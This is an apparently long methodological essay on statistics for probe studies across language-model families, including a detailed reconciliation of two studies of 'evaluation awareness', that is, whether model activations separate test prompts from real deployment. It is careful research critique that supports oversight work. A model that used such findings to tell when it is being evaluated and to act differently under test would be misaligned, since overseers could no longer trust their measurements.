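The remedy is to give each family its own starting level. A simple way is to subtract each family's average score from its scores and its average log size from its log sizes, then fit one line to all the results. In the invented data, the slope of this line is exactly 0.02 per doubling of model size. Families with only one model don't affect the slope because they contain no comparison between sizes.

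### A regression with families and tasks

When families improve with size at different rates, a regression can give each family its own slope on log size as well as its own intercept. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on exam questions in 91 languages. From 8B to 70B, Llama 3.1 improved from 34.7% to 54.5%, while Apertus improved only from 38.0% to 38.5%. A common slope would describe neither family, even with separate intercepts.

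For probes, such a regression could be

$$\log E_{it} = \mu + a_k + c_t + (\beta + b_k + d_t)\,x_i + m_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

$E_{it}$ is the probe error of model $i$ on task $t$, $k$ is the model's family, and $x_i$ is the logarithm of its size. The average slope over families and tasks is $\beta$, which is negative if larger models have lower error, so $-\beta$ corresponds to Wu and Wei's $\alpha$. The other terms are:

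- $a_k$ and $b_k$, how far family $k$ departs from the average level and slope.
- $c_t$ and $d_t$, the same for task $t$, since some tasks are harder and some improve more with size.
- $m_i$, how far model $i$ lies from its family's line on every task, for example because of an unlucky training run.
- $\varepsilon_{it}$, whatever is left.

This is a mixed-effects model. It treats the family terms as draws from a bell curve and estimates the width of that curve, which is the heterogeneity between families. In the R package lme4, the formula is

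`log(error) ~ log(size) + (log(size) | family) + (log(size) | task) + (1 | model)`

Leaving out a term can make the intervals too narrow. Without $m_i$, for example, the regression would treat six tasks on one model as six independent checks of the effect of size.

The wrong term can also make an interval too wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With an effect for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of a difference between models was 0.0157, about the same as in an unpaired test. Adding question effects lowered it to 0.0130. In another experiment, on simulated data that contained groups, the fitting software estimated the spread between groups as zero, which makes the regression equivalent to one that ignores the groups. This can easily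 happen with five families, so it is worth checking the estimated spreads before trusting the interval.

A simpler regression with a common slope, like the one Wu and Wei used to compare measures of size, gives the most weight to families whose models vary widely in size. For truth, Qwen2.5 would get roughly 70% of the weight.

### Pooling five published slopes

When studies report only a slope for each family, random-effects pooling can combine them. Let $\alpha_k$ be the slope of family $k$, $s_k$ its standard error and $K$ the number of families. Start with weights $w_k = 1/s_k^2$, so that precise slopes count more, and compute the weighted average $\bar{\alpha}$. Then

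$$Q = \sum_k w_k(\alpha_k - \bar{\alpha})^2$$

measures how much the slopes disagree relative to their standard errors. If all families had the same true slope, $Q$ would be about $K - 1$ on average. Any excess becomes an estimate of the variance of the true slopes:

$$\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{Q - (K-1)}{\sum w_k - \sum w_k^2 / \sum w_k}\right)$$

New weights $w_k^* = 1/(s_k^2 + \tau^2)$ give the pooled average $\hat{\alpha}$. When $\tau^2$ is large, these weights are nearly equal, because even a perfectly measured family is only one draw from a varied population. The Hartung-Knapp method calculates the standard error of this average from the observed spread of the slopes:

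$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\sum w_k^*(\alpha_k - \hat{\alpha})^2}{(K-1)\sum w_k^*}$$

The 95% interval for the average is $\hat{\alpha} \pm t_{K-1}\,\text{SE}$, where $t_{K-1}$ is the multiplier from the $t$ distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The prediction interval, for the slope of a family outside the sample, is

$$\hat{\alpha} \pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + \text{SE}^2}$$

Wu and Wei's five slopes for the all-layer probe on truth are 0.216 (Qwen2.5), 0.405 (Qwen3.5), 0.335 (Gemma-4), 0.104 (Ministral-3) and 0.174 (OLMo-3). Their published intervals cover only probe seeds, so the simplest honest analysis ignores the $s_k$ and weights the families equally. The mean is 0.247 and the standard deviation 0.122. With five families, $t_4 = 2.78$, and the interval for the mean is

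$$0.247 \pm 2.78 \times \frac{0.122}{\sqrt{5}}$$

or about 0.10 to 0.40. With equal weights, the prediction interval is

$$0.247 \pm 2.78 \times 0.122 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

or about −0.12 to 0.62.

The interval for the mean measures how precisely the five families determine the average slope of families like them. An average slope of 0.10 would mean that each doubling of size lowers the error by 7%, and a slope of 0.40 would mean that it lowers the error by 24%. The interval excludes zero, which supports the claim that error falls with size on average. The prediction interval applies to someone about to probe a new family. It includes slopes at which the error rises by 9% per doubling and slopes at which it falls by 35%, so the five slopes are of little use for planning that study.

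More families would narrow the interval for the mean much more than the prediction interval. If 100 families had the same mean and standard deviation, the interval for the mean would be 0.22 to 0.27, but the prediction interval for a new family would still run from about 0.00 to 0.49.

The choice of standard errors matters less than one might expect, as long as the analysis allows for heterogeneity:

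| Analysis | Mean | Interval for the mean | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.247 | 0.10 to 0.40 | −0.12 to 0.62 |
| Random effects, errors from probe seeds | 0.247 | 0.10 to 0.40 | −0.13 to 0.62 |
| Random effects, errors from scatter of models | 0.260 | 0.12 to 0.40 | −0.06 to 0.58 |
| One slope for all families, errors from probe seeds | 0.230 | 0.22 to 0.24 | none |

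In the second and fourth rows, the standard errors are calculated from the published seed intervals and range from 0.006 for Qwen2.5 to 0.026 for Gemma-4 and OLMo-3. The third row starts from the standard error of 0.02 that Wu and Wei give for the Qwen2.5 fit. If the other families' models scatter around their fitted lines as much as Qwen2.5's do, their narrower size ranges imply standard errors of roughly 0.06 for Qwen3.5, 0.08 for Gemma-4, 0.11 for Ministral-3 and 0.10 for OLMo-3.

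The interval in the last row is too narrow because it was computed without random effects. It is about a fifteenth as wide as the others and excludes every family's measured slope. With the seed-based errors, $Q$ is 152, whereas we would expect about 4 if the slopes were equal. With the larger errors, $Q$ is about 12, so the evidence that the true slopes differ is still fairly good ($p \approx 0.02$) but much weaker than it appears from the published intervals.

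The prediction interval is based on a normal distribution, which may describe slopes poorly. All five slopes are positive, and error also fell with size in every other combination of task and family, so a negative slope in a new family seems less likely than the interval implies. The interval is wide mostly because there are only five families.

### What to do with few families

Five slopes give an imprecise estimate of the average and an even less precise estimate of the spread. If slopes follow a bell curve, the standard deviation of 0.122 is compatible with true values from 0.07 to 0.35. The $t$ multiplier matters with so few families, because the usual 1.96 would give an interval for the mean of 0.14 to 0.35, which is about 30% too narrow. Two families would need a multiplier of 12.7, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful.

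If three families happen to have nearly the same slope, the Hartung-Knapp interval can be narrower than their measurement errors justify. A common safeguard is to also compute the ordinary random-effects standard error, $1/\sqrt{\sum w_k^*}$, and use the larger of the two standard errors. For mixed-effects regressions, the Kenward-Roger and Satterthwaite methods make small-sample corrections similar to Hartung-Knapp.

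Another check is to repeat the analysis with one family left out at a time. With equal weights, the mean of the remaining four slopes varies from 0.21 (without Qwen3.5) to 0.28 (without Ministral-3). The interval always excludes zero, but only barely without Gemma-4, when it runs from 0.02 to 0.43. So the conclusion that error falls with model size on average doesn't depend on any one family, though the estimated slope changes with the families included.

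The best way to narrow the interval is to add families, even small ones. For the last-token probe on truth, the slopes of the same five families are 0.279, 0.468, 0.457, 0.055 and 0.288, with a mean of 0.31 and an interval from 0.10 to 0.52. Wu and Wei also fitted Nemotron-H (0.42) and Qwen1.5 (0.33) with this probe, using only five models. Including them narrows the interval by more than a third, to 0.20–0.46. Part of this is luck, since both slopes are close to the mean. Probing five more sizes of Qwen2.5 would have barely narrowed the interval.

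### Rank tests and many comparisons

Some researchers prefer tests that use only the order of the scores, such as the Friedman test. It ranks the sizes within each family and checks whether the same sizes rank highly in all of them. It doesn't matter whether the scores are AUROCs or probe errors, or whether one family's scores are all lower than another's. Mandujano Reyes used the test to check his comparison of six models, and the result agreed with his main analysis ($p = 0.0005$). But he had a ranking for each of 1,497 questions, whereas a comparison of sizes has only one ranking for each family.

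If size has no effect, the chance that $m$ sizes rank in the same order in all $K$ families is $1/(m!)^{K-1}$. For three families with three sizes each, this is $1/36$, or 0.028, which is the lowest $p$-value the Friedman test can give. If two neighbouring sizes are swapped in one family, the $p$-value rises to 0.19. With two sizes per family, the lowest possible $p$-value is 0.0625 even with five families. A non-significant Friedman test on so few families and sizes is therefore not evidence that size has no effect.

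The test also does not use the order of the model sizes, so any ranking that is consistent across families gives the same result. Page's trend test uses the expected order and has more power. With three families and three sizes, perfect agreement with that order would occur by chance with probability $1/216$. Neither test estimates how large the effect is. Both also need matching sizes in every family, which would mean discarding four or five of the seven Qwen2.5 models.

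Testing many models, tasks or layers creates the opposite problem, too many significant results. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if they were all equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about nine or ten significant differences. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of the trials. For his six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three after.

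The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, $M$. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. It orders the $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/M$, the next with $0.05/(M-1)$ and so on. It stops at the first failure. Suppose five families have $p$-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 for an effect of model size. Four are below 0.05, but only one is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01. Holm's thresholds are 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two pass and the third fails.

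For exploratory work, the Benjamini-Hochberg method may be more suitable. It limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones, rather than the chance of having any false results. It finds the largest $p$-value that is no greater than its rank times $0.05/M$, then counts that result and all those with smaller $p$-values as significant, which gives four in this example. A single test chosen in advance, such as whether the average slope differs from zero, needs none of these corrections, so it makes sense to name that test before looking at the results. Choosing the best layer is also a multiple-testing problem and needs its own correction.

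The Python library *evalci* (2026) supports these analyses, including paired comparisons, related questions and multiple testing. According to the accompanying paper, all the routines it uses are decades old. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an independent observation.

### Families are related too

Random-effects pooling treats families as independent, which is doubtful. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 come from one developer, and models from different developers may have been trained on the same web pages or on the outputs of the same larger model. In Kim and colleagues' largest dataset, with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also made more similar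 errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

Models' names don't always show whether they are related. In Kim and colleagues' data, a model from Google and one from Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A researcher can look for such cases in a probe study by checking how often each pair of models' probes misjudge the same examples. This check can't establish whether two models are independent, because their probes may also share errors when examples are mislabeled.

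Grouping families by developer is one way to test how much ancestry matters. Averaging the slopes of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 into one value leaves four developers and modestly widens the interval for the mean slope, from 0.10–0.40 to 0.06–0.41. The effect on an average level could be larger, since shared training data are more likely to move all of a developer's scores up or down together than to change the slope.

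### Should families be pooled at all?

A team that wants to monitor a Qwen3.5 model needs the Qwen3.5 slope, 0.405, and has little use for an average of 0.247. It is also unclear what population the average describes, because the five families are not a random sample. Researchers can only probe models whose developers release the weights, and they tend to choose well-known ones. If one family improves four times as fast as another, the most useful next step may be to find out why, and an average doesn't help with that.

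Reporting each family separately can also mislead. With standard errors based on the scatter of the models, Qwen2.5's slope of 0.216 is clearly above zero, while Ministral-3's slope of 0.104 is within one standard error of zero. These results don't show that size matters in one family and not in the other, because the difference between the slopes is 0.112, with a standard error of about 0.11.

Pooling helps most with families that have few sizes, such as Ministral-3. A mixed-effects regression pulls each family's slope towards the average, and pulls uncertain slopes further. In the random-effects analysis with scatter-based errors, Ministral-3's slope moves from 0.104 to about 0.20 and OLMo-3's from 0.174 to 0.22, while Qwen2.5's stays at 0.22. If the true slopes vary as the method assumes, these estimates have smaller errors on average than slopes estimated separately for each family. They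 could still be misleading for a family that is truly unusual, because the method would treat part of its difference from the average as noise.

A study of a few families should start with a plot of every model, with a separate line for each family, and a table of the slopes and their standard errors. A pooled average with its prediction interval is worth adding if the probes, tasks and label counts were the same throughout. With two or three families, it is usually better to leave the average out.

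## Why did two studies of evaluation awareness reach opposite conclusions?

Two studies used the same kind of probe to find out whether larger language models distinguish tests from ordinary use more clearly. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (September 2025), by Maheep Chaudhary, Ian Su and colleagues, reports that the probe score rises with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (June 2026), by Archit Manek, reports that the score falls with size in one model family and moves up and down in another.

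Both studies measure evaluation awareness by how well a probe can tell test prompts from deployment prompts (those from ordinary use), using only the model's activations. Other researchers use the term differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measures whether a model can make this distinction when prompted for an answer. It treats the model's tendency to consider whether it is being tested, and to act on its conclusion, as separate from that ability. A high probe score doesn't guarantee the ability or the tendency.

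### The shared method

The method comes from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which probed Llama-3.3-70B. Its contrast set has 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each with the options "Yes" and "No". Every question appears twice, once with each answer, so the two copies differ only in the final letter, A or B. "Yes" is option A for about half the questions, so that the probe doesn't just separate A from B. At each layer, the probe is the difference between the mean activations at the answer letter for copies whose answer implies testing and for copies whose answer implies deployment.

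The test set is 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled testing and half deployment. The researcher projects every token of a prompt onto the probe's direction, averages the results, and reports the AUROC of the best layer. Nguyen and colleagues got 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, and random directions scored 0.517. But they tried the random directions only at the probe's layer, so this baseline doesn't account for choosing the best of 80 layers.

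### The reported rise with size

Chaudhary and colleagues applied the method to instruction-tuned models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. They plotted these scores with a smoothed line that rises with model size, and called the relationship a power law.

The paper gives its total as 15 models from four families, but it names only ten outside Qwen: five Gemma 3 models, two Phi-3, two Llama 3.1 and one GPT-OSS. The other five may be Qwen2.5 models, which the main analysis excludes. If so, the trend is based on ten models. All the models below 3B are Gemma 3, and the only one above 27B is a Llama 3.1 model, so differences between families could explain part of the trend at both ends.

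The trend between score and model size is less certain when fewer models are tested. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reanalysed the files released with both studies and gives a correlation of 0.60 between score and size for one of them. The 95% interval would be 0.13 to 0.85 with 15 independent models and −0.05 to 0.89 with ten. Models in one family aren't independent, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

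Chaudhary and colleagues excluded Qwen because its scores did not rise with size and its best layers were often late in the network. They took this as a possible sign of contamination, meaning that the models had seen benchmark material in training. The original plan seems to have included Qwen, since the abstract of a forum version of the paper, *Evaluation awareness scales predictably in open weights*, still describes the Qwen and LLaMA families. Dropping a family partly because it doesn't follow the trend makes the trend look more general than it is. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although it was also an outlier, with its best layer at layer 3.

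They also ran GPT-OSS-20B with three chat templates. The default template gave a substantially higher score than the other two, and they suggest this is probably because the model's developers had optimised that template. The test covers only one model, but it shows that a score can change when only the formatting does. Using each developer's own template is reasonable, but it means the text around the prompts differs between model families.

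### The reported fall and the shift in depth

Manek probed 11 models and also asked each one directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or from deployment:

| Model | Best AUROC | Relative depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
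| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, has the highest score, and Gemma 2 27B, the second largest, has the lowest. Across all 11 models, the correlation between AUROC and the logarithm of size is −0.55, compared with 0.60 in the earlier study.

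In Qwen and Gemma, the best layer for probing is late in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Manek suggests that small models may pick up local cues that become readable only after much processing, while large models may encode the distinction more abstractly, making it readable earlier.

The paper's definitions suggest that the probe for Qwen2.5 14B could have separated the two kinds of test prompt because their tokens differ. The model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.021 is layer 1, and Manek reads the activations before each layer's computation. At that point, the vector for the answer letter depends only on whether the letter is A or B. The probe's direction can therefore contain only the difference between the vectors for A and B, or rounding error if the letters are perfectly balanced. If the code matches the paper's description, a direction with no information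 about evaluations reached an AUROC of 0.754.

For the 32B model, probes work best at layer 2, after a single layer of processing. Chaudhary and colleagues also found that layer 2 was best for this model, so the result is repeatable, but it does not necessarily mean that the model recognises tests that early.

The best layer is also hard to identify reliably. When Noël resampled the test prompts, its position varied across 26% of the layers in the median model and 83% in the worst case. The best depth may really shift with model size, but a single best layer per model isn't enough to show it.

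The last column of the table shows a gap between probe scores and the models' answers. The Qwen 1.5B and 3B models have the highest probe scores in their family, yet their answers are no better than guessing. Part of the gap could come from comparing AUROC with accuracy. A model that answers "evaluation" to almost everything gets an accuracy near 0.5, even if that answer is slightly more likely for real tests. In addition, Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

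### Had the models seen the test set?

The contamination reports that Chaudhary and colleagues cited were not about this test set, so Manek ran two checks on it. In one, Manek gave each model the first 60% of each of 50 test questions to continue, then compared the continuations with the real endings using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence two texts share on a scale from 0 to 1. All 11 models scored between 0.11 and 0.16, and Qwen did not stand out. This is fairly good evidence that none of them had memorised the questions word for word.

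The other check used perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Contamination should make perplexity lower on the test questions than on similar questions from elsewhere in the dataset. Instead, it was higher for every model, by a factor of 1.18 to 6.31. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison questions overlap with the test set and, as Noël points out, the two groups differ in format. Neither check can rule out that a model was trained on a lot of text about AI evaluations in general.

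Noël tested for contamination in another way, by building probes from 36 wordings. If small Qwen models score high because they have seen the test set, they should score high with any wording. They outscored the larger Qwen models with 18 of the 36. The pattern that was part of the reason for excluding Qwen therefore depends on the wording, although contamination remains possible.

### Pooling the three slopes

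A negative correlation over 11 models doesn't show that scores fall within each family. Fitting a separate line to each of Manek's families gives these slopes:

| Family | Number of sizes | Change in AUROC per tenfold size | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6 | −0.008 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 | 3 | −0.150 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | −0.375 | 0.071 |

The standard errors are based on an error of 0.024 in each AUROC, which is the value for an AUROC of 0.75 with 200 examples per class. The slopes differ far too much to treat them as equal. $Q$ is about 39, and it would average 2 if the true slopes were equal. Someone who assumed one common slope would estimate it at −0.053, with an interval from −0.08 to −0.03, and conclude that evaluation awareness falls with size.

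With random effects, the mean slope is −0.16, and the Hartung-Knapp interval runs from −0.61 to 0.29. Because the interval includes zero, it supports neither a common rise nor a common fall. The steepest slope also has the weakest support, since it comes from two Llama models that differ in size by only a factor of three.

The calculation leaves out two things. First, all the models were tested on the same 400 prompts, so their errors are correlated and the slopes are probably more precise than the table suggests, which would make the disagreement clearer. Second, choosing the best layer inflates weak scores more than strong ones, so Gemma's true decline may be somewhat steeper than the measured one. Even with both corrections, three families would be too few to estimate an average well.

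### Which differences could explain the conflict?

| | Chaudhary and colleagues | Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the main analysis | Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 |
| Sizes per family | 5, 2, 2 and 1 (models named in the paper) | 6, 3 and 2 |
| Size range | 0.27B to 70B | 0.5B to 32B |
| Excluded | Qwen2.5 | None |
| Contrast set and test set | 203 questions, 400 prompts | The same |
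| Score | Distance of AUROC from 0.5 | AUROC |
| Layer | Best on the test prompts | Best on the test prompts |

The exclusion of Qwen explains part of the conflict. Qwen2.5 is the only family that both groups probed, and both found that its scores don't rise steadily with size. They disagree about whether that result should count against a general trend.

Outside Qwen, the studies have no model in common. Gemma 3 may improve with size while Gemma 2 gets worse, because Google changed the architecture and training between generations. Nobody seems to have tested this by running both generations through the same code. That would require only eight models of at most 27B parameters and would be the most direct test of whether the models or the procedures explain the opposite conclusions.

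A study that tests only a few sizes per family can easily find a trend in either direction. Manek's six Qwen models form 15 pairs, and the larger model has the higher AUROC in seven and the lower in eight. A study with two Qwen sizes could therefore have reported a rise or a fall. The small number of sizes can't explain the Gemma 2 result, though, because the larger model scores lower in every pair.

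Folding AUROC around 0.5 could also affect the trend. If one layer has an AUROC of 0.25 and another has 0.70, the first ranks higher with folding (its distance from 0.5 is 0.25, against 0.20) and the second ranks higher without it. Manek describes the score as the highest AUROC over layers, with deployment as the positive class, but also says that it should be read without regard to direction. Scoring the same activations both ways would show whether folding changes the trend.

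Both studies choose the best layer on the test prompts, so this choice alone can't explain why they disagree. Noël estimated how much it adds to Chaudhary and colleagues' scores. Subtracting that amount lowered the correlation between those scores and model size only from 0.60 to 0.56.

Details that papers usually leave out may matter more. Noël wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fit the published descriptions but differ in choices such as which tokens to average and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance in scores, more than any other single factor.

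Noël also found two released score files in which the layers and the test prompts appear to be swapped. Scoring the files as stored reproduces the published figure, while swapping the axes back does not. Whether the trend with model size is positive or negative depends on which orientation is right. Noël does not say which study the files belong to and takes no position on which orientation was intended. Until someone settles this, one of the two published trends is in doubt.

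### The same models with 36 wordings

In the main experiment, Noël wrote six introductions that describe an evaluation and six that describe deployment. Each of the 36 pairs gives one probe, built from the same tasks under both introductions. The scores below show how far the AUROC is from 0.5 for four Qwen2.5 models. All three rows use the same evaluation introduction, which describes a trial that human supervisors monitor.

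| Deployment introduction | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. This mix of signs was not just noise from having four models. When Noël split the test prompts into two halves and fitted the slopes on each, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78. Both signs also appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, although most wordings gave a positive trend (67% in Qwen3 and 83% in OLMo-2).

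Noël's conclusion that wording caused the opposite signs in the two earlier studies goes too far. Both studies appear to have used the same 203 questions from Nguyen and colleagues, and a shared contrast set can't explain why their results differ. The 36 wordings also change the introduction to a task, whereas the 203 questions change only the answer. The experiment does show that a trend found with one contrast set may disappear or reverse with another, so the trend in either study might too. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking of models needs about nine or ten wordings.

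### What else separates the test prompts

A more basic problem with the test set is that its testing and deployment prompts can be told apart almost perfectly by their words alone. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real requests from users, such as one for a lecture on project planning. A bag-of-words classifier that Noël trained on these prompts reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts.

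When two classes differ this much, even a random direction separates them to some extent. If $\delta$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, a random direction has on average

$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. For Noël's models, this predicts an AUROC of 0.57 at a typical layer, and the measured average was 0.60. Choosing the best layer raises it further.

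Noël computed a null baseline for Manek's scores by randomly swapping the "testing" and "deployment" labels within pairs of the contrast set and repeating the search over layers. For the four Qwen models up to 7B, directions found with these random labels had scores 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as the published scores. The 7B model's published score was 0.190 away from 0.5, which was less than its baseline distance.

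Manek's released notebook contains two ways of formatting the prompts, and it isn't clear which one produced the published numbers. One model clearly beat its baseline with the first format, two others did with the second, and none did with both. The ups and downs in the Qwen scores are therefore weak evidence about evaluation awareness. Checking the models of Chaudhary and colleagues in the same way would require running all of them again, and nobody seems to have done it.

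*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested whether such probes react to format. It used Llama-3.1-8B and four groups of prompts, covering evaluation and deployment in both benchmark and casual formats. A probe trained in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests, labelled 94.5% of user requests as evaluation after a language model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. It labelled none of the casual evaluation prompts as evaluation. A probe trained on all four groups labelled 7.2% of the rewritten user requests and 100% of the casual evaluation prompts as evaluation.

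The improvement suggests that the activations contain information about more than format. But the casual evaluation prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, and the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. Testing the probe on evaluation prompts from a source not used to train it would help to rule this out.

Later work gives little reason to expect probes to produce one consistent score for each model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested four contrastive directions on four benchmarks and found median AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.56. One direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark and below chance on another.

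*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) asked 37 open models to classify transcripts. AUROC rose by about 0.07 per tenfold increase in size, and instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. This is some evidence that larger models are better at recognising tests when asked, but it can't settle which of the two probe studies is right, because it measures the models' answers, not how well a probe can read the distinction from their activations.

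## Do probes in different models find the same representation?

Equal probe accuracy is weak evidence that two models represent a property in the same way. For example, a truth probe on one model may respond to whether a statement is true, while a truth probe on the other responds to how familiar it sounds. If both probes are 80% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, they give the same answer on only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of statements, whereas they agree on all of them if they make the same mistakes.

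Comparing the probes' weights doesn't settle the question either. Within one model, researchers usually compare two directions $u$ and $v$ by cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. It is undefined for models of different width, whose probes have different numbers of weights. For two models of equal width it has a value, but an arbitrary one. As Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain, someone could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust the weights that read them, and the model's outputs would stay the same. Probes trained on the original and on the rotated copy would give every text the same score. Yet after a random rotation at a width of 4,096, the cosine between the two probes would usually be within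 0.03 of zero.

### Comparing scores instead of weights

Cosine similarity can mislead even within one model, because probes with very different weights can rank texts in nearly the same order. Suppose a model's activations have only two dimensions, with variances of 100 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$. Their cosine similarity is −0.92, so they point in nearly opposite directions, but the second dimension varies so little that both probes' scores depend almost entirely on the first.

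Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, study a measure that takes this into account:

$$\text{MCS}(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test texts. The formula gives the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on those texts, which is 0.995 in the example.

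*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used this measure to explain why some truth probes work on a new dataset and others fail. It compared each probe with one trained on the new dataset. The Mahalanobis similarity between the two explained 98% of the variance in AUROC on the new data, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. The activations had 8,192 dimensions but effectively varied along fewer than 100, so most of the weights in an ordinary cosine were noise.

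Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models, several layers and 24 datasets. Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 93% of the variance in every condition, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% in one. They also derived why the relationship is almost a straight line. If a probe separates the two classes of the new dataset by $s$ standard deviations (its $d'$), then

$$\text{MCS} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

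As $s$ grows, this curve flattens much as AUROC does. At $s = 1$ the similarity is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and at $s = 2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92. The approximation assumes equal class sizes and a comparison probe that separates the new classes very well. When that probe was a difference of means, the share of variance explained fell to 79%. The calculation also requires labels from the new dataset, and a researcher who has those can measure the AUROC directly, so I would use the approximation more to compare directions than to predict scores.

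The formula works only within one activation space, but a researcher can correlate probe scores from two models of any width by running both on the same texts. It is best to do this separately for each label, because two probes that both separate equal-sized classes by two within-class standard deviations have an overall correlation of 0.5 even if they have nothing in common except the label. A high correlation among the true statements alone would show that both probes tend to score the same true statements closer to false.

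### Comparing whole activation spaces

Other measures compare how two models arrange a set of texts, without any labels. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Run both models on the same $n$ texts, put the activations in matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per text, and subtract the average of each column. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

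where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. The same number comes from comparing $XX^\top$ with $YY^\top$, two $n \times n$ tables that show how similar each model makes each pair of texts. These tables have the same size whatever the models' widths. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional, and rotating either model's activations doesn't change it.

Mutual nearest neighbours is a simpler measure. For each text, it takes the $k$ texts with the closest activations in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. If four of ten neighbours are the same on average, the score is 0.4. The score depends only on the order of the distances.

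A high score on either measure doesn't guarantee that two models represent a particular property in the same way. If whether a statement is true affects the activations only slightly, two models could have a CKA of 0.95 and still encode truth in unrelated ways.

### Wider models look more alike

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that CKA has a null baseline well above zero. Suppose the activations of two models are unrelated, and each value varies independently with a variance of 1. The matrix $C = X^\top Y/(n-1)$ holds the measured covariance between every value in one model and every value in the other. All the true covariances are zero, but each measured one differs from zero by chance, with an expected square of $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_x d_y$ of them, so

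$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C \rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

After the division in CKA, the baseline grows with $d/n$, the ratio of width to the number of texts. For two models of equal width it is approximately $d/(d + n - 1)$. The baseline for mutual nearest neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, which doesn't depend on width at all. With 1,024 texts and $k = 10$, unrelated activations would give these scores:

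| Width of both models | CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 896 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,584 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

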